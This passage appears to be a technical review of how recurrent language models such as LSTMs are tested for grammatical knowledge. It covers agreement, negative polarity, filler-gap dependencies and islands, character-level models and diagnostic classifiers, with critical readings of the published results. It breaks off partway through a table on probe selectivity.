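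| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructions | 8 | 2 | 18 | 21 |
| Original sentences | 119 | 41 | 373 | 442 |
| Unigram | 54.6 / 54.1 | 65.9 / 42.5 | 67.8 / 63.1 | 60.2 / 54.0 |
| 5-gram counts | 63.9 / 52.8 | 63.4 / 43.4 | 72.1 / 61.7 | 73.5 / 56.8 |
| 5-gram LSTM | 81.8 / 78.0 | 70.2 / 58.2 | 90.9 / 77.5 | 91.5 / 85.7 |
| Full LSTM | 92.1 / 85.5 | 81.0 / 74.1 | 94.7 / 80.8 | 96.1 / 88.8 |

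On nonce sentences, the 5-gram counts did about as poorly as word frequency, because the training text contains few if any of these word sequences. The full LSTM did 19 to 33 percentage points better. Its accuracy was lower on nonce sentences than on the originals, by about 7 points in three of the languages and by 14 in Hebrew, so familiar word combinations helped it but don't explain most of its success.

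The 5-gram LSTM is a tougher comparison. In Hebrew and Russian, the full LSTM beat it by only about 3 points on nonce sentences. A five-token window can include the first agreeing word when only three words intervene, and the average distance was only 3.6 words in Hebrew and 4.5 in Italian. Some Italian items also contain a closer clue. In "un film inutile ma almeno festivo e giovanile" (a useless but at least festive and youthful film), the last adjective agrees with "inutile", but "festivo" is also singular and much nearer. The Hebrew and Russian scores are therefore better evidence that the LSTM generalises to new word combinations than that it tracks number over long distances. The English gap of 16 points is better evidence of long-distance tracking, but it comes from the smallest test set.

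The original English set has 41 sentences, so each one is worth 2.4 percentage points. The published averages imply that 25 of them have a clause between subject and verb and 16 have two joined verbs. If these sentences were a random sample, the standard error of the 81.0 per cent score would be about 6 points. The paper gives a spread of 2.0 points, but that measures variation among the five best models on the same sentences. The nonce set is nine times larger, but it reuses the same 41 sentence frames.

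Gulordava and colleagues also compared accuracy with perplexity across the 68 LSTMs they had trained for each language with different settings. Models with lower perplexity tended to have higher agreement accuracy, with correlations from r = −0.55 in Hebrew to r = −0.78 in English. They infer that learning abstract syntax helps a network model language. This is possible, but the tested constructions are so rare that getting them right barely changes perplexity. Even in Hebrew, where they are most common, each occurs in about 0.8 per cent of sentences on average. More units or better training settings might improve both measures without one causing the other.

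The same paper compares the LSTM with native Italian speakers, who saw each sentence up to the critical word and chose between its singular and plural forms, with an average of 9.5 judgments per sentence. They were right 94.5 per cent of the time on original sentences and 88.4 per cent on nonce sentences, only 2 to 3 points above the LSTM. People also tended to do better on the sentences where the LSTM gave the right form a larger advantage. The gap was larger for some constructions. When a sentence joined two verbs across the first verb's object, people scored 94.0 per cent on original sentences and the LSTM scored 83.3.

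### Dependencies other than agreement

Researchers can also test a model by comparing its surprisal at the same word in different contexts. The word "ever", for example, usually needs a negative word in the right position earlier in the sentence. "No bill that the senator likes has ever found any support" is grammatical, but "The bill that no senator likes has ever found any support" is not, because "no" is inside the relative clause.

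Futrell and colleagues wrote 26 such items, each with "no" in the first position, the second, both or neither. They measured the surprisal of "ever" in Google's LSTM and in the 650-unit English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues. In both models, "no" at the start of the sentence lowered the surprisal of "ever", as it should. But "no" inside the relative clause also lowered it, which it should not. If they had made only the first comparison, both models would have appeared to have learned the rule.

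Reflexive pronouns gave a similar result. In "The lumberjack who is related to the hairdresser cut herself", the pronoun has to refer to the lumberjack, whom readers stereotypically take to be a man. For Google's LSTM, the irrelevant "hairdresser" lowered the surprisal of "herself" as much as a matching subject did. The 650-unit LSTM showed no reliable association between occupations and pronouns, even in simple sentences such as "The lumberjack cut himself". Futrell and colleagues left that model out, since testing where an association applies requires a model that has the association. Their conclusion that no tested model learned the rule for reflexives therefore rests on one model.

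Both models did better at anticipating structure that a sentence still needs. After "As the doctor studied the textbook", English requires a main clause, such as "the nurse walked into the office". Futrell and colleagues measured how much adding "As" changed the surprisal of two endings, the main clause and a full stop. They did not compare the endings directly because the clause has more words, whose surprisals add up. In both LSTMs, adding "As" made the main clause less surprising and the full stop more surprising. In the smaller model, this effect weakened as the researchers inserted longer and more complex phrases after "the doctor".

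### Adapting the test to character models

An analyst testing a character model has to compare the probabilities of whole strings, and each added character lowers a string's probability. For the German LSTM trained by Hahn and Baroni, which averages 1.51 bits per character, one extra letter makes a string about 2.8 times less probable on average. The strings being compared therefore have to be the same length, which ruled out existing test sets.

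German articles suit this test because "der", "die" and "das" all have three letters, so phrases that differ only in the article have the same length. For each of 4,581 nouns, Hahn and Baroni gave the model a phrase with each of the three articles, as in "der sehr rote Baum" (the very red tree). The adjective ending "-e" is the same for every gender, so it doesn't reveal the noun's gender. The model's input has no spaces to mark where words end, so they put full stops around each phrase. Otherwise, "Baum" could be the start of "Baumwolle" (cotton), which is feminine and needs "die".

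The baseline picked the article that most often came right before the rest of the phrase in the training text. It did about as well as the character LSTM when the phrase had no adjective, because nouns often follow their articles directly. With a random adjective before the noun, it fell to chance (33 per cent), because that exact combination of adjective and noun had rarely occurred in the training text. The LSTM still tracked the noun's gender, while the simple recurrent network dropped to chance as more words separated the article from the noun. The LSTM's result rules out memory for exact phrases, but a network could still succeed through simpler heuristics that ignore sentence structure.

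In another German test, the model had to choose between "dem" and "des" depending on whether the noun was dative or genitive. The LSTM's accuracy stayed well above 80 per cent even with three words between the article and the noun. For Italian, Hahn and Baroni used pairs such as "il congeniale candidato" and "la congeniale candidata" (the congenial male or female candidate). They excluded adjective-noun combinations that occurred in the training text, so the phrase-counting baseline performs at chance.

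| Italian test, accuracy in per cent | Character LSTM | Simple recurrent network | Word LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of article and noun | 93.1 | 79.2 | 97.4 |
| Gender of article and adjective | 99.5 | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| Number of article and adjective | 99.0 | 84.5 | 100.0 |

The first row is based on about 15,000 pairs. The other two are based on only 88 and 99 pairs, built from three very common adverbs and frequent adjectives, so their near-perfect scores are less impressive. Still, a network that has never received text divided into words can match the forms of two words separated by a third.

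### How test items go wrong

If one form is more common than the other, a model can score well without using the context. Its accuracy will then be high where the common form is right and low elsewhere. In the data of Linzen and colleagues, 68 per cent of subjects are singular, so a model that always chose the singular would be right 68 per cent of the time. The best remedy is to test each pair of forms in both a singular and a plural context, because a model that always prefers the same form then scores exactly 50 per cent.

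Hahn and Baroni tested whether two LSTMs assigned a higher probability to the dative "roten" than to "rote" after the German preposition "mit" (with), as in "mit der sehr roten" (with the very red one). To check for frequency effects, they removed "mit" and everything before it, then ran the test again. Both LSTMs did worse without the preposition, so the frequency of "roten" can't fully explain their success. "Roten" is also one letter longer than "rote", so any bias toward shorter forms would have lowered the character model's score. When the correct form is shorter, such a bias can look like grammatical knowledge. Splitting the results by which form is longer would reveal this bias.

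Word models have trouble with rare words, because they usually replace every word outside their vocabulary with the same symbol. If both verb forms are outside the vocabulary, they get identical probabilities and the item tests nothing. If the subject is outside it, the symbol doesn't show whether the subject is singular or plural. Gulordava and colleagues avoided this by using only original sentences in which the model's vocabulary included every word from the first agreeing word to the second, as well as the alternative form of the second. Linzen and colleagues replaced rare words with part-of-speech labels, which distinguish singular from plural nouns. These labels revealed the number of 7.1 per cent of the subjects to their networks.

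Excluding unknown words can also make models harder to compare, because they may be tested on different words. In Hahn and Baroni's test of "dem" and "des", the word model's vocabulary lacked at least one form of 81.3 per cent of the nouns, so they scored that model only on the rest. The character model was tested on all the nouns. It did only slightly better on the reduced set, so the selection doesn't explain much of the difference between the two models.

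Ambiguous items are harder to find automatically. One English sentence in the set of Gulordava and colleagues begins "if you have any questions or need". The program counted the verb "need" as correct and "needs" as an error, but "questions or needs" is also grammatical. Such items probably explain why, for joined verbs in English, the LSTM scored 67.5 per cent on original sentences but 82.5 per cent on nonce sentences, although removing the meaning should make the task harder. The random replacements used to make the nonce sentences had removed much of the ambiguity.

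Human judgments help catch bad test items, since an item that many native speakers get "wrong" is probably flawed. In one Italian nonce phrase, roughly "orchard of rules truly pedestrian", the intended form of "pedestrian" describes the orchard, but people and the LSTM both chose the form that describes the rules. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian benchmark covering 50 grammatical phenomena, collected ratings from at least 50 people for each item in its initial set and kept 493 pairs after further validation.

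### Recurrent models on current benchmarks

Researchers now call this approach targeted syntactic evaluation, which *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) traces to 2018 work by Marvin and Linzen. The older test items are still in use. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applies the English sets of Linzen and Gulordava to transformers with billions of parameters. That paper's main benchmark is BLiMP, which has 1,000 English minimal pairs for each of 67 phenomena.

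Haller, Golde and Akbik (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements*, provide a direct comparison between a modern recurrent model and a transformer on BLiMP. The recurrent model uses mLSTM layers, the matrix-memory design from xLSTM, and has 270 million parameters to the transformer's 250 million. Both learned from the same 10 or 100 million words, with up to ten passes over the text. These are the BLiMP accuracies, in per cent, for three learning rates:

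| Learning rate | Recurrent, 10M words | Transformer, 10M words | Recurrent, 100M words | Transformer, 100M words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 63.1 | 64.5 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| 0.0004 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 74.6 | 72.4 |
| 0.0005 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 74.5 | 72.5 |

The recurrent model scored higher in five of the six comparisons, by up to 2.2 points. But when Haller and colleagues trained it three times with the same settings on 100 million words, its scores ranged from 74.4 to 76.5, a spread nearly as large as its biggest lead. The two architectures are probably about equally good at this scale. These figures come from a quick evaluation for comparing training checkpoints. In the full evaluation, their final models scored 67.0 and 74.7, but the one trained on 100 million words also used attention over a window of recent tokens, so it was not purely recurrent.

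These scores are well below human level. In the original BLiMP study, 20 people judged 335 pairs each. Individuals were right about 90 per cent of the time, and their combined judgments were right 96 per cent of the time. The gap also appears in transformers. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model they reviewed that was trained only on next-token prediction, a GPT-2 transformer trained on 100 million words, scored 75 per cent. The best model overall scored 86 per cent, but it was also trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides.

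An average over BLiMP's 67 phenomena can also hide failures on rarer constructions that the benchmark wasn't designed to cover. Bazin and colleagues report that LSTMs and transformers trained on about 10 million words of conversations with children scored barely above chance on two such constructions. One is the parasitic gap, as in "Which report did you file without reading?", where "which report" is the object of both "file" and "reading". The other appears in questions such as "What did Mary buy and John sell?", where "what" is the object of both verbs.

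## Ruling out explanations that need no abstract knowledge

A network that chooses the right verb form in a nonce sentence can't have memorised that sentence, but it may still be using something simpler than a rule of grammar. Abstract knowledge here means a regularity that a model applies to words, forms or constructions it could not have memorised. To test for it, an analyst needs items that are new to the model and for which the rule and the simpler explanations predict different answers. A correct answer is evidence only against the explanations that predict a different one.

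The sentence "The keys that the man holds are rusty" is a useful test item because it gives the model two verbs to predict:

| Rule the model might follow | After "The keys that the man" | After "The keys that the man holds" |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the first noun | hold (wrong) | are |
| Agree with the nearest noun | holds | is (wrong) |
| Agree with the verb's own subject | holds | are |

The standard item, "The keys to the cabinet are", is less informative, because a model that always matched the first noun would pass.

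### Suffixes on invented words

The simplest alternative to abstract knowledge is memorization of particular combinations. Many English suffixes attach to only one kind of word. For example, "-ment" follows verbs, as in "containment", "-hood" follows nouns and "-ness" follows adjectives. A character model that had only memorized "containment" and "nationhood" would appear to have learned these restrictions, so Kementchedjhieva and Lopez tested their LSTM on made-up bases.

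They took the bases from the model's own output, in which about one token in 20 was not a real word. They kept invented words that didn't look cut off and to which the model gave nearly as much probability as real ones. A classifier trained on the LSTM's hidden states sorted these into nouns such as "cosmony", verbs such as "restruct" and adjectives such as "nucleent". For each of 19 suffixes that attach to only one category, they compared the suffix's average probability after the invented nouns, verbs and adjectives.

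Eleven of the 19 suffixes were most probable after the right kind of base. For example, "-ment" was more than twice as probable after verbs as after nouns or adjectives. The paper reports a success rate of almost 70 per cent, but 11 out of 19 is 58 per cent. Random choice among three categories would get about six right, and would get 11 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time if the suffixes were independent. They aren't fully independent, since "-able" and "-ably" are nearly the same ending. So the model probably generalises beyond memorised words, but not reliably enough to conclude that it has learned a general rule.

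In one of the errors, the model made the suffix "-ion" most probable after nouns, although it attaches to verbs. A plausible explanation is that the bases of these words, such as "populat", appeared mostly inside nouns. In the training data, 18,945 words ended in "-ion", while their bases occurred without it only an estimated 9,755 times. The classifier labelled "population" a noun throughout, whereas it labelled "renewable" a verb until it reached "-able". Kementchedjhieva and Lopez argue that such errors aren't necessarily evidence against syntactic awareness, but a model that only tracked which strings of letters occur in which contexts would make the same error.

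The model's freely generated text contains similar, partly regular errors. "Breaked" and "indicatement" apply real patterns to verbs that are exceptions. "Therapie" and "applie" drop the "-s" from "therapies" and "applies" but keep the spelling change from "y" to "ie".

The test is also somewhat circular, because the model generated the bases and a classifier applied to its hidden states labeled them. It shows that "-ment" is more probable after states that the classifier labels as verbs, but it doesn't show that English speakers would take "restruct" for a verb. Some bases, such as "algoritum", also resemble real words, so analogy with a single familiar word could explain part of the result. A stronger test would use bases invented by the researchers and placed after "they will" or "the".

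### Position and nesting

A model could also follow a rule about position, such as "agree with the first noun". High scores on English agreement don't rule this out, because the first noun is often the subject. Kuncoro and colleagues found that modelling sentence structure explicitly improves agreement, which suggests that plain LSTMs don't always use that structure to choose the verb form.

Nested clauses are a harder test because the model has to track several unfinished dependencies separately. Futrell and colleagues gave Google's LSTM and the 650-unit English LSTM 20 openings, each in two versions. One version needs two verbs, such as "The author who the editor", and the other needs three, such as "The manuscript that the author who the editor". Each network completed each opening nine times, and the researchers counted a completion as correct if it had the right number of verbs and each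 agreed with its subject.

Both networks usually succeeded when an opening needed two verbs, but neither could reliably produce three. According to unpublished figures that Futrell and colleagues cite, people correctly complete nearly all openings that need two verbs, but only 40 to 60 per cent of those that need three. The networks did worse than people on both kinds. Since people also do worse when three verbs are needed, a network's failure on these openings is weak evidence that it lacks the rule.

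Success on two verbs is also weak evidence that the network has the rule. All the nouns in the published examples are singular, so agreement with the first noun, the nearest noun or the real subject would give the same verb forms. The test shows whether the network keeps track of how many verbs are still due, but showing that it matches each verb with the right noun would require items that mix singular and plural nouns, such as "The keys that the man holds are".

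Futrell and colleagues also tested whether the networks' predictions depend on an interpretation of the sentence so far. In "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet", readers usually take "brought" as the main verb and have to revise that reading at "tripped". The surprisal of "tripped" was high in both networks. It was lower when "brought" was replaced with "given", which can't be a main verb there, and lower still when "who was" made the relative clause explicit. The networks therefore used "given" as partial evidence of a relative clause, whereas a strict grammatical rule would treat it as conclusive.

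The same paper reports a test in Japanese, where "shika" (only) requires a negative verb in its own clause. A character-based LSTM learned that "shika" makes a negative verb more probable. But when the verb in the same clause as "shika" was affirmative, the LSTM still assigned a higher probability to a negative verb in the main clause, where it couldn't satisfy the requirement. The LSTM had learned that "shika" goes with negative verbs, but not that the two must be in the same clause.

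### A preference that happens to suit English

A network might also look grammatical because of a bias that happens to match the language. In "Andrew had dinner yesterday with the nephew of the teacher that was divorced", either the nephew or the teacher could be divorced. English speakers more often choose the teacher, the nearer noun, and linguists call this choice low attachment. Spanish speakers more often choose the nephew, which is called high attachment. A network that favoured recent nouns would therefore match the preference of English speakers but not that of Spanish speakers.

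Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models Always Learn English-Like Relative Clause Attachment*, tested five LSTMs trained on English Wikipedia and five trained on Spanish Wikipedia. They used sentences in which a relative clause could describe either of two nouns, and made one noun plural so that the clause's verb could agree with only one of them. The English networks gave the verb roughly twice the probability when it agreed with the nearer noun. The Spanish networks had no preference on the 24 sentence pairs from an earlier study of human readers. On a larger set that the researchers generated by substituting other nouns, the Spanish networks slightly preferred the nearer noun, whereas Spanish speakers prefer the farther one.

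The paper's control experiment shows that LSTMs can learn either preference, despite the word "always" in the title. Davis and van Schijndel trained networks on 120,000 sentences of an artificial language. When every relative clause attached high, 20 sentences with relative clauses were enough to produce a preference for high attachment. In a second experiment, a tenth of the sentences had relative clauses, and the proportion that attached high varied. The networks preferred high attachment when at least 50 per cent of the clauses attached high, and low attachment when 40 per cent or fewer did.

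These thresholds help explain the Spanish result. Among unambiguous relative clauses in Spanish Wikipedia, low attachment is 69 per cent more frequent than high attachment, so only about 37 per cent of the clauses attach high. Networks trained on artificial languages with similar proportions preferred low attachment. The Spanish networks may therefore have learned the pattern in their text correctly. Davis and van Schijndel suggest that people interpret sentences using knowledge that isn't reflected in how often they write each structure. If so, training on more text wouldn't help.

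Their other English experiment is stronger evidence against the claim that the networks know the rule. In "Everybody ignored the boy that the girls hated that was boring", "was boring" can only describe "boy". Yet the English networks made the verb two to three times as probable when it agreed with the nearer noun. The grammar forbids low attachment here, so a general preference for it doesn't make this answer right.

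Such stacked relative clauses are rare, and the human figures in the comparison are estimates from a study of a different kind of agreement. Still, the same type of network often predicts a main verb that agrees with its subject rather than with a nearer noun. A set of separate heuristics for particular constructions would fit both results, but a "first noun" rule, a "nearest noun" rule or a structural rule that applies everywhere would not.

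### Learning unnatural languages

If LSTMs learn English because they favour the kind of structure that human languages have, they should do worse on languages without it. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, retrained the 650-unit LSTM on three altered versions of its English training text. Each alteration began at a random point in the sentence, which a special marker identified:

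- In the reversed version, the rest of the sentence ran backwards, so "The man whose dog barks likes apples" became "The man whose dog", the marker, then "apples likes barks".
- In the repeated version, one random word appeared 23 times before the sentence resumed. In the test sentences, this was the wrong form of the verb.
- In the shuffled version, a fixed random mapping replaced every later word with another word from the vocabulary.

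They then measured agreement across the altered stretch, using the English test set of Gulordava and colleagues. The networks chose the right verb form 79.3 per cent of the time in both ordinary and reversed English. Accuracy was 75.6 per cent with the shuffled vocabulary and 73.2 per cent with the repeated word, where the standard error was largest, at 4.6 points. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with standard errors this large, the study could easily have missed a real drop of five points. The networks clearly learned a good deal of agreement in all four languages.

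Mitchell and Bowers conclude that the networks don't learn as people do, because people struggle with unnatural structures. The human evidence they cite is mixed. In one study, learners never mastered a rule that put a marker on the third word of a sentence. In another, German speakers did learn unnatural rules, such as forming questions by reversing the sentence, but responded more slowly and showed different brain activity. Both studies also tested people who already had a first language.

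These accuracies are mainly evidence about whether an LSTM is a good model of human learning. They don't show that a network trained on ordinary English lacks an abstract rule, since a flexible learner could acquire natural and unnatural rules equally well. If anything, choosing "barks" after 23 copies of "bark" requires a network to retain the number of "dog" rather than just repeat the last word.

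The same paper's analysis of the weights bears more directly on abstraction. For each test sentence, Mitchell and Bowers calculated how a small change in each LSTM weight would affect the singular verb form's score minus the plural's. They then compared these lists across sentences using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

Different verbs after the same opening had similarities around 0.35. When both the opening and the verb differed, the similarities clustered near zero, so learning from one sentence would hardly affect the other. In the network trained on reversed text, by contrast, the natural and reversed versions of the same sentence had similarities around 0.7 when tested on the same verb. Mitchell and Bowers infer that the network has no unified mechanism for agreement and uses different weights for different sentences.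 This fits the finding by Lakretz and colleagues that separate units handle agreement over short and long distances.

They also compared sentences that need a singular verb with sentences that need a plural one. If a single mechanism tied the verb to its subject, strengthening it should make the singular form more probable in the first kind and less probable in the second, so the similarity would be negative. More than 75 per cent of these similarities were positive. But a change in the weights can also make singular verbs more probable everywhere, which would raise the similarities even if the network had a common agreement mechanism.

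### Questions with a missing object

The remaining possibility is that a network has learned a rule for some constructions but not others. The best-studied case is the filler-gap dependency. In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", "what" is the filler, and the gap is the empty place after "devoured" where an object would usually be. English requires the filler and the gap to occur together, so "I know that the lion devoured at sunrise" is ungrammatical because it lacks a filler, and "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise" is ungrammatical because it lacks a gap.

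Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, tested Google's LSTM and the 650-unit LSTM on all four combinations. Their measure, the licensing interaction, is

(S(what, no gap) − S(that, no gap)) − (S(what, gap) − S(that, gap))

where S is the surprisal of the words after the verb. Suppose that replacing "that" with "what" adds 1 bit when there is an object and removes 3 bits when there is a gap. The interaction is then 1 − (−3) = 4 bits. It is zero if the model treats filler and gap as unrelated.

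The interaction between filler and gap was exactly zero for a 5-gram model, but clearly positive in both LSTMs for gaps in subject, object and prepositional positions. Adding up to 12 words between the filler and the gap hardly weakened it. The interaction shrank when the clause already had another gap, as it should, because one filler usually licenses only one gap. Memorised word sequences can't easily explain these results together.

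English also forbids gaps in certain positions, called islands. Wilcox and colleagues counted an island as learned if the interaction was significantly smaller there than in a comparable permitted position.

| Forbidden position of the gap | Ungrammatical example | Google's LSTM | 650-unit LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause with "whether" | I know what Alex said whether your friend devoured at the party | Learned | Partly learned |
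| Clause with "after", "before" or "while" | I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed on the wrong shelf | Learned | Learned |
| Relative clause | I know who the family bought the painting that depicted last year | Learned in 3 of 4 comparisons | Learned in 4 of 4 |
| Prepositional phrase inside a subject | I know who the painting by fetched a high price at auction | Not learned | Not learned |

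In the last row, the two networks failed in opposite ways. A gap in a prepositional phrase is acceptable inside an object ("I know who the family bought the painting by last year") but not inside a subject. Google's network treated the gap as acceptable in both positions, and the smaller network treated it as unacceptable in both.

*What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, used expectations about gender to test whether the networks simply lose information inside complicated clauses. Some of these expectations carried over into islands, so the networks can transmit information into such clauses and the blocking is specific to fillers and gaps. The study also found more islands on which the networks fail, including clauses that serve as subjects.

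Chaves (2020), the main critic of these experiments, argues in *What Don't RNN Language Models Learn About Filler-Gap Dependencies?* that the networks learn the dependency and its islands only very imperfectly. He conjectures that they picked up surface regularities of the text instead.

If the networks had learned one abstract rule for filler-gap dependencies, what they learned from one construction should help with another. *Filler-gaps that neural networks fail to generalize* (2020) tested this with cumulative priming, which measures how exposure to one construction changes a model's predictions for another. The study found evidence that the networks had a general representation that filler-gap dependencies exist, but no evidence that they had learned the tested constraints as shared across constructions.

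Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, instead retrained the 650-unit LSTM twice, each time with 864 extra sentences of one construction, half of them with a gap. They used clefts in one run and topicalisations, in which the object moves to the front, in the other. The table gives the interaction between filler and gap in their statistical model. Negative numbers mean the network learned the dependency.

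| Construction | Original network | With extra clefts | With extra topicalisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question: "I know what Mary bought today" | −0.905 | −0.954 | −1.128 |
| Cleft: "It is these snacks that Mary bought today" | −0.947 | −1.024 | −0.610 |
| "These snacks are tough to buy here" | −1.887 | −1.878 | −1.871 |
| Topicalisation: "These snacks, Mary bought today" | 0.200 | 0.800 | −0.115 (not significant) |

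Howitt and colleagues conclude that the network learns each construction separately. The first column supports this conclusion best, because the network had learned the dependency in three constructions but failed on the fourth. The retraining results are less conclusive. Training on extra clefts barely changed performance on simple clefts, so there was little improvement to transfer. Training on extra topicalisations didn't teach the network topicalisation, so this experiment couldn't test transfer either. Each condition also seems to use only one network, so a new random seed could have caused some of the differences.

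Their analysis also shows that a single number for the whole dependency can mislead, because a network can get a strong interaction by learning that a gap needs a filler without learning that a filler needs a gap. After training on topicalisations, the network learned that a gap needs a filler, but it still assigned lower surprisal to "The snacks, Mary bought the cheese", which has a filler but no gap, than to "In fact, Mary bought the cheese".

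Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, study sentences with two gaps, such as "Which report did you file without reading?". Networks trained on ordinary text did poorly on these, but adding examples to the training text made one network's predictions agree with human judgments. So the network could represent the pattern but had seen too few examples. They use such results to ask whether the text contains enough evidence to learn the rule. If a good general learner can't learn the rule from the text but children know it, some of their knowledge may be innate. In *Some thoughts on Lan et al. 2024* (2025), a reading group shares the aim of this research but questions how to interpret the model results. The inference depends on the network learning about as much as the text allows, and an LSTM's failure can't show that it did.

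### What the two sides disagree about

The evidence for grammatical competence is strongest for agreement and embedded questions. LSTMs choose the right verb form in most nonce sentences. They also link fillers to gaps in several positions and across a dozen extra words, whereas a 5-gram model shows no such link. Some of their failures resemble human ones. Both LSTMs and people struggle with doubly nested clauses, and for both, a misplaced "no" makes a wrongly used "ever" less disruptive. Wilcox and colleagues infer that a learner doesn't need a built-in bias towards hierarchical structure, though they note that their networks were trained on far more words than a child hears. The researchers don't claim that the networks can sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical.

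The argument against abstract knowledge is that the networks apply what they have learned unevenly. They make a verb agree with its subject across one kind of relative clause, but with the nearest noun in another kind. What they learn about three filler-gap constructions doesn't extend to topicalisation, and earlier work cited by Howitt and colleagues found that networks tend to do better on constructions that are more common in text. If a network has to learn a rule again for each construction, it hasn't learned the rule that linguists attribute to speakers, even if its rule works for words it has never seen together.

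Both sides accept most of the individual results, including the failure on islands inside subjects. They disagree in part about how strict the test for an island should be. Wilcox and colleagues count a significant reduction in the licensing effect as evidence of an island, because people's judgments of islands are also graded. Howitt and colleagues' strictest criterion requires the effect of the filler to disappear inside the island. Their original network never met this criterion, although it passed the looser test for embedded questions.

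Studies report conflicting results on whether learning transfers between constructions. The priming study found some shared representation of filler-gap dependencies, while Howitt and colleagues found none. Howitt and colleagues also cite several studies in which language models generalised to structures that the researchers had removed from the training text. Removing a construction avoids the main weakness of Howitt and colleagues' own design, because the network must learn about the missing construction from the others. Removing topicalisation or clefts, and training several networks per condition, would directly test whether an LSTM's knowledge of fillers and gaps extends beyond the constructions it has seen.

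## Decoding information from the hidden state

Two networks could predict the same verb forms but store grammatical number in different ways. One might represent "plural" the same way for every noun, while the other has a separate representation for each plural ending. An analyst has to look at the hidden state to tell them apart. They can train a diagnostic classifier to read a property such as number from the state, or pass the state through the language model's own output layer to see which words it makes probable.

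### Training a diagnostic classifier

The analyst first freezes the language model, so that its weights can't change. The next step is to run the model on words or sentences with known labels, such as "singular" and "plural", and record its state at a chosen point in each. The analyst then fits a small classifier to some of these recordings and tests it on the rest. A common choice is logistic regression:

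p(plural) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w · h is the sum of the coordinates of the state h, each multiplied by a weight, and b is a constant. For a made-up state (0.5, −0.2) with weights (4, 5) and b = 0, the sum is 2 − 1 = 1, so the probability of "plural" is 0.73.

The German character LSTM that Hahn and Baroni trained has 1,024 units per layer, so a classifier that reads one layer has 1,025 parameters. When trained on only 20 words, such a classifier can almost always label those 20 perfectly, even if the labels are random, so its accuracy is informative only on words outside that training set.

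The choice of layer can change the result a lot. *From Language to Language-ish* (2020) trained a classifier to predict part of speech from each layer of a three-layer character-based LSTM. Its accuracy was 69.8 per cent on the first layer, 76.1 per cent on the second and 60.3 per cent on the third, so using only the top layer would have underestimated what the network encodes.

The choice of time step also matters. A character model can't identify the word "Apfel" from its first three letters, so Hahn and Baroni recorded the hidden state after each word's last character. They trained a simple classifier on few examples so that it could succeed only if the property was easy to read from the state.

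The analyst also needs a baseline other than chance, because a classifier can beat chance by using spelling alone. A more useful one is a network that has learned how words are spelled but has never seen them in context.

### Nouns, verbs and German plurals

Hahn and Baroni used the autoencoder, which learns to reproduce single words, as their baseline. Their noun and verb test used 500 nouns and 500 verbs per language, with matched endings. The classifier learned from ten nouns and ten verbs, then labeled the other 980 words.

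In their second test, the classifier learned to tell singular from plural using German nouns whose plurals end in "-n", "-s" or "-e", such as "Radios". They then tested it on nouns that form the plural only by changing a vowel, such as "Apfel" and "Äpfel" (apple and apples). They matched the singular and plural training words in length and in how often they ended in "-e", because plurals tend to be longer and often end in "-e". The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

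| Network | Noun or verb, German | Noun or verb, Italian | German number, familiar plural endings | German number, vowel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 65.1 | 82.8 | 61.4 | 51.9 |
| Simple recurrent network | 82.0 | 91.9 | 65.4 | 56.7 |
| Character LSTM | 89.0 | 95.0 | 71.5 | 60.8 |
| Word LSTM, words in its vocabulary only | 97.4 | 96.0 | 97.1 | 97.5 |

The classifier was trained on only 20 words, so it can't have memorised the class of the other 980. The character LSTM's states for most German nouns must therefore share something that its states for verbs lack, even when the nouns and verbs both end in "-en". But all these words were in the LSTM's own training data, so it could have learned each one's typical contexts separately. The result shows that the LSTM represents nouns from its training data similarly, but doesn't show that it could classify a new word.

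The number test is more informative about abstraction. A classifier that had only learned to detect the endings "-n", "-s" and "-e" would find none of them in "Äpfel". The autoencoder's 51.9 per cent suggests that spelling barely helps with these nouns, although it helps somewhat with the familiar endings. The LSTM's 60.8 per cent probably comes from something else that "Äpfel" shares with "Radios", such as occurring with plural articles and verbs. If so, the LSTM's representation of number is partly independent of how a noun marks the plural.

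It is only partly independent, because accuracy was 71.5 per cent on the familiar endings. Hahn and Baroni also tested plurals in "-r", such as "Lieder" (songs), and the LSTM did considerably better on this unfamiliar ending than on vowel changes. The word LSTM had no such difficulty with vowel changes, because it has a separate vector for each word and receives no information about spelling. Its near-perfect scores show that the text contains enough information about number, at least for the more common words in its vocabulary.

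The vowel-change test is also small, with 38 plurals and their singulars. The published standard error of 0.6 points reflects only the choice of training words. If the 76 test words were a random sample, the standard error could be as large as 5.6 points, which would put the LSTM only about two standard errors above chance.

### How much the classifier learns by itself

A diagnostic classifier might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the state. If the state identifies the current word, a powerful classifier with enough examples can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb.

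*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a measure called selectivity, which is a classifier's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. In the control task for parts of speech, every word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. For example, "dog" might always be tagged as an adjective and "eat" as a number. No language model could have learned these tags from text, so the classifier has to memorise the tag for each word.

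They tested ELMo, which combines an LSTM that reads text forwards with one that reads it backwards. The untrained network in the table is a bidirectional LSTM with random weights that receives ELMo's trained word vectors. All figures are in per cent or percentage points.

| Classifier and network | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
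| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
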